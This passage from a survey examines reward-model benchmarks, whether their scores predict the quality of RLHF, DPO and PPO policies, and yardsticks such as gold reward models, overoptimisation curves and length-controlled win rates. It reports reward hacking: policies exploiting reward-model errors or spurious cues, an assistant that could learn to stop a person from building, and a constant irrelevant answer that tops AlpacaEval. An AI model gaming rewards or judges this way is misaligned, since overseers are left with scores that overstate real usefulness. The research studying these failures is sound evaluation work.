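In RMGAP, the same response can be right for one prompt and wrong for another, whereas the benchmarks above treat a response as right or wrong for everyone. Zhou and Li started with 1,097 ordinary requests and had language models write four responses to each, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote four new prompts for each request, each making a different response the right one. For example, one request is to define armed robbery. A short, formal response is right for a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is right for a prompt that asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

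Under this design, a reward model gains no advantage from recognising general quality. If it always gives the same response the highest score, it is right for one prompt in four, the same as chance. The best of 24 scorers chose the right response 49.27% of the time. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and measured how often a scorer ranked all four responses in the same order each time. They report this consistency separately from accuracy because a scorer can be consistently wrong.

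Each RMGAP prompt states what the user wants, so a single reward function could get every item right. This makes the test closer to following instructions than to handling the conflicts between annotators that no single reward can fit. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, and people inspected 20% of the items, so it is uncertain how closely the prompts resemble the way people express their preferences.

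In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the right answer depends on which user is asking. Each of its 2,830 items has a question from one user, a record of that user's earlier questions, and a list of things the user wants the answer to cover. For each item, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the list and another that deliberately avoids it. Human annotators gave the first kind at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the second kind about 1.5.

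The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Ma and colleagues present this as a failure to personalise, although the reward models in the main test see neither the user's history nor the list of personal criteria. The models can therefore succeed only when those criteria overlap with what makes an answer good in general, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap is why the scores are above chance. The rejected responses are also slightly worse in general. Annotators rated them about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, which gives an ordinary reward model some basis for preferring the other response.

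When Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier questions to the prompt, accuracy fell, probably because the reward models had never learned to use this history. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria, and gave the reward models that list instead. Accuracy recovered and often exceeded its level without any history, but it remained well below the near-perfect accuracy the researchers report as the upper limit.

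## Whether benchmark scores predict trained models

Two reward models can get the same benchmark score and still differ in how useful they are. Suppose the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. One reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0, and another scores them 2, 0 and 1. Each orders two of the three pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 67%. But if a developer uses them to pick the best of the three responses, the first model picks B, which has a true reward of 1, and the second picks A, which has a true reward of 2.

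A benchmark that counts only the top choice would distinguish these two reward models, but it could also exaggerate the difference. With β = 1 and the usual reference policy, the best RLHF policy earns an average true reward of 1.01 under the first reward model and 1.04 under the second. With β = 0.5, the figures are 1.05 and 1.48. How much a reward model's error reduces true reward therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores, including the choice of β.

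This is an example of the objective mismatch that Lambert and Calandra warn about, in which success at one stage of RLHF doesn't carry over to the next. Developers still rely on benchmarks because they are quick to run. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while training and testing a policy takes far longer. Several research groups have therefore trained policies with different reward models and checked whether the benchmark scores predicted the results.

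### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used reward models to train policies, then had people judge the results. They chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined its own training set. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The draw was the same for all nine reward models. They then trained nine copies of Llama using DPO with identical settings, so the copies differed only in which reward model had labelled their data.

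Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these copies with each other and with the original model, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The table's third column is the rank correlation between the reward model's and the visitors' rankings of 20 other language models. The last column is the trained model's Arena score, a Bradley-Terry score calculated from the votes.

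| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Agreement with visitors' ranking | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
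| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Only the top four models are clearly better than the original, and the four below it could be equally good. The gains are also modest, since the best trained model's 38-point lead on the usual Elo scale means that people prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. Reward model size was a poor guide to the scores. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest one.

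Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.71 for the overall accuracies in the table. Agreement with the visitors' ranking had almost no correlation with the results. The Gemma-based Skywork model, for example, ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as visitors did but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. Such errors may not affect a ranking, but in this experiment the reward model had to choose between answers from the same language model, and every wrong choice went into the training data.

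Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but this doesn't mean that a developer should prefer reward models with low scores. The researchers had selected all nine reward models for doing well on that test, so their scores differed only slightly, and some of those differences could reflect tuning to the test. A sample that included poor reward models might have given a positive correlation.

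Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they summarised accuracy by a low quantile across categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Adjusting the Arena scores for length and formatting reduced the best model's lead over the original from 38 to 32 points and slightly lowered the correlations with human-vote measures, but did not change the correlations with the tests of correctness.

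The experiment covered only DPO on a fixed set of answers. The reward models never scored responses from a policy that was already being trained on their scores, so the policy had little opportunity to learn to exploit their errors. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Choosing answers and training with PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model with RewardBench 2. For best-of-N sampling, the 8-billion-parameter supervised version of Tülu 3 wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per question. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the Math domain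 predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

This result depends partly on which language model wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but so many of those models' 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made less difference. Even the results on different tests stopped correlating. A high benchmark score may therefore be less useful to a developer whose language model already answers most questions correctly.

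For PPO, they trained the same Tülu model with 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests each time. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. A version trained with DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models scored 60.3. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy. Those in the first three rows started from Tülu models, and those in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of the model Tülu 3 builds on.

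| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu origin, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu origin, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu origin, only Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct origin | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine well-matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but all produced policies of similar quality. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Above a fairly low threshold, a higher benchmark score brought no visible gain. Malik and colleagues note that an earlier study by Ivison and colleagues found the same. The plateau may partly result from their reporting the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any decline that a weaker reward model caused later in training.

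Of the 17 reward models, the three that started from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing from 16 answers, but they barely helped when used for PPO training. The one with the top benchmark score, 72.6, raised the policy's score from 54.1 to only 54.5.

Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72, but it is positive only because of three controls that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels. Without them, the correlation is about −0.72, because the mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results. For best-of-16 sampling, the correlation across the remaining 14 reward models is still positive, at about 0.65. Other benchmarks do no better at predicting the PPO results for these 14. The correlation is about −0.81 for the first RewardBench and −0.29 for Frick and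 colleagues' human votes, the measure that had worked best with DPO.

Training data alone doesn't easily explain the effect of origin. One Llama-based reward model was trained on the same Tülu comparisons as several Tülu-based ones, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, but its policy scored 56.4 while theirs scored between 59.5 and 60.3. The data matter too, since Tülu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons also did worse. Skywork's comparisons came from different prompts than the ones used in PPO. The Tülu data, by contrast, include responses from the Tülu model itself, which are similar to the policy's.

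Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the published reward model as it is. Their evidence covers one policy and two closely related model families. They left out reward models whose tokenizers differ from the policy's because these are harder to use in PPO, so the size of the performance loss with a more distant family is unknown.

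### Accurate scores that barely differ

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025), which shows that success in RLHF depends on both accuracy and reward variance, meaning how widely the reward model's scores vary over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Training can be slow even with an accurate reward model if it gives all those responses nearly the same score.

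The reason is visible in the training update. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number θ for each response, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The average reward then changes with the number for response y at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average score. Training raises responses that score above this average and lowers those that score below it. If every score is close to the average, each step is small.

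Suppose one reward model scores A, B and C at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which is the correct order. Another scores them at 1, 2 and 0, which puts B above A. Under the usual reference policy, the variance of the scores is 0.006 for the accurate reward model and 0.76 for the inaccurate one. With equal step sizes, the inaccurate reward model initially raises the true average reward about nine times as fast, mostly by moving probability away from C. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, the accurate reward model would still produce the better policy, which would always answer A, while the inaccurate one would produce a policy that always answers B. But a developer who stops training early could get a better policy from the inaccurate reward model.

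Multiplying the accurate model's scores by ten would fix this example, and training programs often standardise scores for this reason. A single scale factor doesn't help when a reward model gives responses very different scores on some prompts and nearly identical scores on others.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 0.61 under the usual reference policy, but only 0.02 under a policy that answers B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each. Training with the same reward model can therefore be fast for one policy and slow for another, and a benchmark with fixed responses cannot detect this. A developer can easily measure the variance before training by sampling several answers per prompt from the policy and scoring them.

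Low variance might explain why the Llama-based reward models were good at choosing answers but poor at training the Tülu policy. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so small differences between them do no harm. But the scale of the scores could also explain the result, because the same β makes the KL penalty stronger relative to smaller scores. Malik and colleagues reduced β from 0.05 to 0.0325 and the Llama-based models still trained the policy poorly, but the scales of two reward models can differ by a much larger factor than this.

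### Correct choices with the wrong explanation

Researchers can test generative reward models on their explanations as well as their choices. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, differed by less than one percentage point. They used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

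Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call spurious correctness, in which a reward model chooses the right response for a bad reason. In their example, a user describes freezing up during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but its explanation mentions only the list. A policy trained on such judgements could earn rewards by adding lists to unsympathetic answers.

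To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined several human annotators' comments into the reference. For the other two benchmarks, it wrote the reference itself after seeing which response was correct. Gemini then identified the main reasons in the reference and checked whether the reward model's explanation contained them. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an explanation that failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

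Their fidelity score counts an item only if both the choice and the explanation are right. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B has an accuracy of 74.7% but a fidelity score of 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 74.1% but a fidelity score of 44.5%. The researchers also trained four reward models. Two learned only from correct choices, and two learned with R-Align, which rewards a choice only if its explanation matches the reference. They then compared the benchmark scores of all the reward models with the average test results of the policies trained on them.

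| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with fidelity score | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The first two columns of correlations come from Lai and colleagues and suggest that accuracy barely predicts training results, while the fidelity score predicts them almost perfectly. The last two columns, calculated from their published scores, leave out RRM-32B. Without it, accuracy is a much better predictor, and on HelpSteer3 it is nearly as good as the fidelity score. RRM-32B is strong evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result, but it is one reward model, and it accounts for much of the difference in how well the two measures predict results.

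The other six are also closely related, since all are Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters or versions that Lai and colleagues trained from them. Two of those versions learned to produce the kind of explanation that earns a high fidelity score, and they led to the best policies of their size, with average test scores of 59.7 and 61.7. But when the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model only on correct choices, its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, while the resulting policy's average rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. For small differences, a higher fidelity score did not reliably mean a better policy.

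### What a few reward models can show

Training a policy for every reward model takes a lot of compute, so most of these correlations come from small samples. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated by a standard method that treats the reward models as independent draws from one population.

| Study | Reward models | Benchmark and outcome | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
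| Malik and colleagues | 113 | RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | RewardBench 2, PPO | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | PPE, votes after DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | HelpSteer3 accuracy, reinforcement learning | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | HelpSteer3 fidelity, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

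Even these wide intervals are too optimistic. In the PPO experiment, removing only the worst of the 17 reward models lowers the correlation from 0.72 to about 0.21, below the entire interval. The calculation assumes that the results scatter evenly around a line, but here one extreme point largely determines the line. Frick and colleagues' result also depends on a few models. Without the two most accurate, both Athene models from a project that involved several of the same researchers, the correlation between overall accuracy and Arena score drops from 0.71 to about 0.28.

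Choosing the best predictor after seeing the results adds to the problem. Frick and colleagues compared seven measures on seven categories of human votes, which gives 49 correlations, plus others for the tests of correctness. With nine reward models, a correlation stronger than about 0.67 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. If the 49 correlations were independent and none reflected a real connection, two or three would still pass by chance. The measures overlap, so the exact number is uncertain. A convincing test would fix the measure in advance and apply it to new reward models.

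A benchmark may also predict an outcome well because both come from the same source. Visitors to Chatbot Arena supplied the votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark as well as the votes on the trained models. If those visitors like a certain style, a reward model that scores that style highly would do well on the benchmark, and models trained with it would do well in the votes. The benchmark is then useful to a developer who wants to please such visitors, but the result is weaker evidence that it would predict success with other users.

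### The choice of correlation

Ma and colleagues tested whether scores on Personalized RewardBench, in which the right answer depends on the user, predict how well reward models work in practice. They used each of six reward models to choose from 16 answers by a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and to train that model with PPO. A larger language model then judged whether the answers met each user's criteria. Ma and colleagues also tested two older sets of personal preferences, taken from Chatbot Arena and the PRISM data set, in the same way. The table gives the PPO results.

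| Benchmark | NDCG | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark looks like an excellent guide by the first measure and a weak one by the second. Spearman's correlation gives equal weight to every position in a ranking. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) comes from research on search engines. It mostly rewards putting the best items near the top, and it is never negative.

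In one common version of NDCG, six items are worth 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst, and an item's points count for less the lower it is ranked. A perfect order scores 1, a random order averages 0.69, and an exactly reversed order scores 0.48. If a benchmark puts the best reward model first and the other five in reverse order, NDCG is 0.89 while Spearman's correlation is −0.14. If Ma and colleagues used this version, the older benchmarks' scores of 0.66 and 0.70 are about what a random order would score.

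With only six reward models, the new benchmark's Spearman correlation is not clearly better than chance either, since a random ranking would reach at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject area, with a margin of error of about three points. Each accuracy is therefore fairly precise, but there are still only six reward models to correlate. Some of the six are also too close to rank with confidence. In one subject area, three scored between 70.6% and 71.8%.

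The comparison also favours the new benchmark because the policies answered questions from that benchmark, and the judge graded them by the same personal criteria that had determined the benchmark's correct responses. Scores on the older benchmarks were tested against results on questions and criteria from a different source.

A measure that emphasises the top of the ranking makes sense for a developer who needs only one reward model, but a more direct measure is how much quality the developer loses by choosing the one with the highest benchmark score. In Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results for the 17 reward models, the loss is zero, because the top scorer on RewardBench 2 also chose the best answers. Under PPO, the same choice gives a policy that scores 54.5, compared with 60.7 for the best available, and so loses nearly all the benefit of training. In Lai and colleagues' experiment,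 the reward model with the highest accuracy on HelpSteer3 also produced the best policy, so a developer who relied on accuracy would have lost nothing, even though its correlation was only 0.37.

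## Yardsticks for trained models

Reward learning, DPO and training on checkers all produce a policy that answers prompts or takes actions, so researchers can compare the policies even when the methods share no reward or scorer. But most measures of a policy resemble the signal that one of the methods trained on, and they tend to favour that method.

### Control tasks with simulated annotators

The cleanest yardstick is a true reward that the researchers know but the learning algorithm doesn't. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of this kind with four simulated tasks: two in which a robot walks, one in which a robot arm presses a button, and one in which the arm sweeps an object into place. A program acts as the annotator, using the true reward to compare two clips of behaviour but giving the algorithm only its preference.

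A perfect annotator would always choose the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues also simulate imperfect ones, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model for clips of H steps:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Big(\lambda\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t(\xi_1) - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t(\xi_2)\Big]\Big)$$

Here λ is the annotator's reliability, and a γ below 1 gives less weight to the early part of a clip.

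| Annotator | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses with Bradley-Terry noise (λ = 1) |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls two clips equally good if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip (γ = 0.9) |

In a ten-step clip, the myopic annotator counts a reward in the first step at 39% of its value, so it prefers a clip that earns 2 points in its last step to one that earns 5 points in its first.

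Lee and colleagues score a trained policy by dividing its average true reward by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. If the first policy averages 600 points and the second averages 800, the score is 0.75. For the robot arm, they use the success rate instead.

They compared two algorithms that learn a reward from comparisons. PrefPPO is a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses PPO. PEBBLE reuses the agent's past experience and relabels all of it whenever the reward model changes. Both used the same pre-training and the same rule for choosing which clips to show. Over ten runs per setting, PEBBLE did better in most tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken annotators. On the four-legged walking robot, the annotators that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the oracle, perhaps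 because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips gives little information about the reward.

All six annotators judge by summed reward, which favors algorithms that make the same assumption. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well an algorithm learns from people who judge by regret, as the subjects in Knox and colleagues' experiments seemed to. Its scores also compare each algorithm with direct training on the true reward, so they measure how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons in tasks where somebody has already written a good reward. But developers mostly use comparisons when nobody can write one.

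### A building task with a hidden goal

Researchers can also use a known goal to compare very different frameworks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share a reward. Only the person knows the goal at first, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions. The assistant has less reason to deceive than under RLHF, because it receives the true reward rather than an annotator's approval.

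Laidlaw and colleagues ran their test in a version of Minecraft. The person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point otherwise. They recorded how much of the house was finished, how many blocks the person had to place or break, and how much of the house the assistant built. The test houses did not appear in training.

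The first experiment compared two algorithms for solving the same assistance game, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. PPO barely helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing, and even the best-tuned version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. It predicts the goal and the person's next actions, then simulates the consequences of its own actions before choosing one, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess. It built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 200 to 158.

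The researchers then compared frameworks using a more capable simulated person. One assistant learned to predict builders' actions, as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. Another started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant through supervised fine-tuning.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
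| Predicts builders' actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This yardstick favors AssistanceZero, which was trained on the same reward the test measures. The fine-tuned assistant was trained without that reward, on only about nine recorded sessions with the expert. People's ratings are more independent evidence. Participants who built a house with each assistant rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

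The comparison does not include RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that annotators would have had to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The test therefore supports assistance games over imitation but does not show how they compare with RLHF.

Using the three measures together also helps make up for the weaknesses of each. In one variant, the researchers rewarded the PPO assistant only for its own blocks, which slightly raised the share of the house it built. They warn that an assistant trained this way could learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

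### Gold reward models

Nobody knows the true reward for open-ended conversation, but researchers can choose a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

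The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Fitting the curve gives a and b, which differ between methods and proxies. The number a is the gain per unit of distance before the proxy's errors start to matter, and b sets how quickly those errors reduce the gain.

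For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and falls to zero at a distance of 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the decline is more gradual because log d grows more slowly than d. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

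Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N if no response comes up twice. For 1,000 responses, the divergence is 5.9, or a distance of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions with N up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A policy can move a long way from its starting point without affecting the reward, for example by switching from one phrasing to an equally good one. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy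 moved but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training the proxy on more data also raises the peak gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If gains were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would increase them by only about a quarter. For the smallest proxy, the square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain.

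Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the useful KL divergence grows in proportion to log M. Training should therefore stop at different KL divergences for two policies whose reward models learned from different amounts of data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses, and they leave training real policies to future work.

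A gold reward model favours methods that learn a single reward, because its labels come from a single reward function. Methods designed for cyclic or conflicting preferences therefore cannot show an advantage. The gold model also makes errors, and a policy that exploits them scores as if it had improved.

### Comparing whole curves

DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the model favours the preferred response by a set margin. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

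With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell. Policies trained with weak penalties often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Among the methods, IPO was the least prone to this decline, and the smallest language model was more prone to it than the larger ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the data's coverage, which let training shift probability towards bad responses outside the data. The accuracy of a policy's implicit reward didn't help detect the decline, because it had no clear relationship with the win rate among models of the same size.

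When quality rises and falls along a curve, comparing two methods at one point can make the worse one look better. Suppose both methods follow the reinforcement learning formula, the first with a = 1 and b = 0.5 and the second with a = 0.7 and b = 0.25.

| Distance d | KL divergence | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
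| 6 | 36 | 0.62 | 1.51 |

The first method does better at a distance of 2 and much worse at a distance of 6. Comparing the two methods after the same number of training steps wouldn't help, because one may have moved much further than the other by then. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they added a length penalty to DPO. The penalised version had higher length-corrected win rates, but ordinary DPO did better at low KL divergence.

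Researchers can compare methods more fairly by training each one with several penalty strengths, saving checkpoints along the way and reporting the whole curve. They can also compare each method at its peak, which is 1.36 for the first method here and 1.51 for the second, but they then need to find the peak on one set of prompts and measure it on another. Otherwise, the method with more checkpoints has more chances to get a lucky score.

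### Length and style in win rates

Most comparisons of chatbots use win rates, which Zhang and Ranganath's theorem supports as the measure grounded in preference data. People choose the better answer on Chatbot Arena, while other benchmarks use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval is a widely used automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo answers each instruction and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than its own. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

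The judge's preference for long answers has a large effect on win rates. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

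$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first two terms represent the general strength of the tested model m and the baseline b. The tanh term represents the effect of length, where s is the typical spread of the length differences. It levels off for large differences because an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

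For example, suppose the strength and difficulty terms add up to −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the tested model's answer is longer by one s. The length term is then 0.61, and the judge prefers the tested model's answer with probability σ(0.41), or 60%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model goes from winning to losing.

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise and detailed instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the improvement just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). Openly available models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from the length of their answers.

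A developer can game the length correction by cutting bad answers down to a few characters, because the formula then attributes their losses to length. GPT-4 answers altered this way had a win rate of 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

People's votes need a similar adjustment. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang add differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind the leaderboard. They divide each difference by the total for both answers, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B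 rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone.

These adjustments rely on observed votes, not experiments that vary only length. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, so the adjustment can remove some of its real advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. People also disagree about what a win rate should measure. If users find lists easier to read, a style-controlled score leaves out something they value. Publishing scores with and without style control lets readers see how much of a lead depends on style.

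### Unreliable judges and selected winners

An automatic judge can be unreliable even with length control. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a system giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another automatic benchmark. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an answer, but a high win rate alone still doesn't prove that a model is useful.

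Judges can also favour their own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three language models judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, but the differences were smaller. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order, so this bias matters most when two policies are close.

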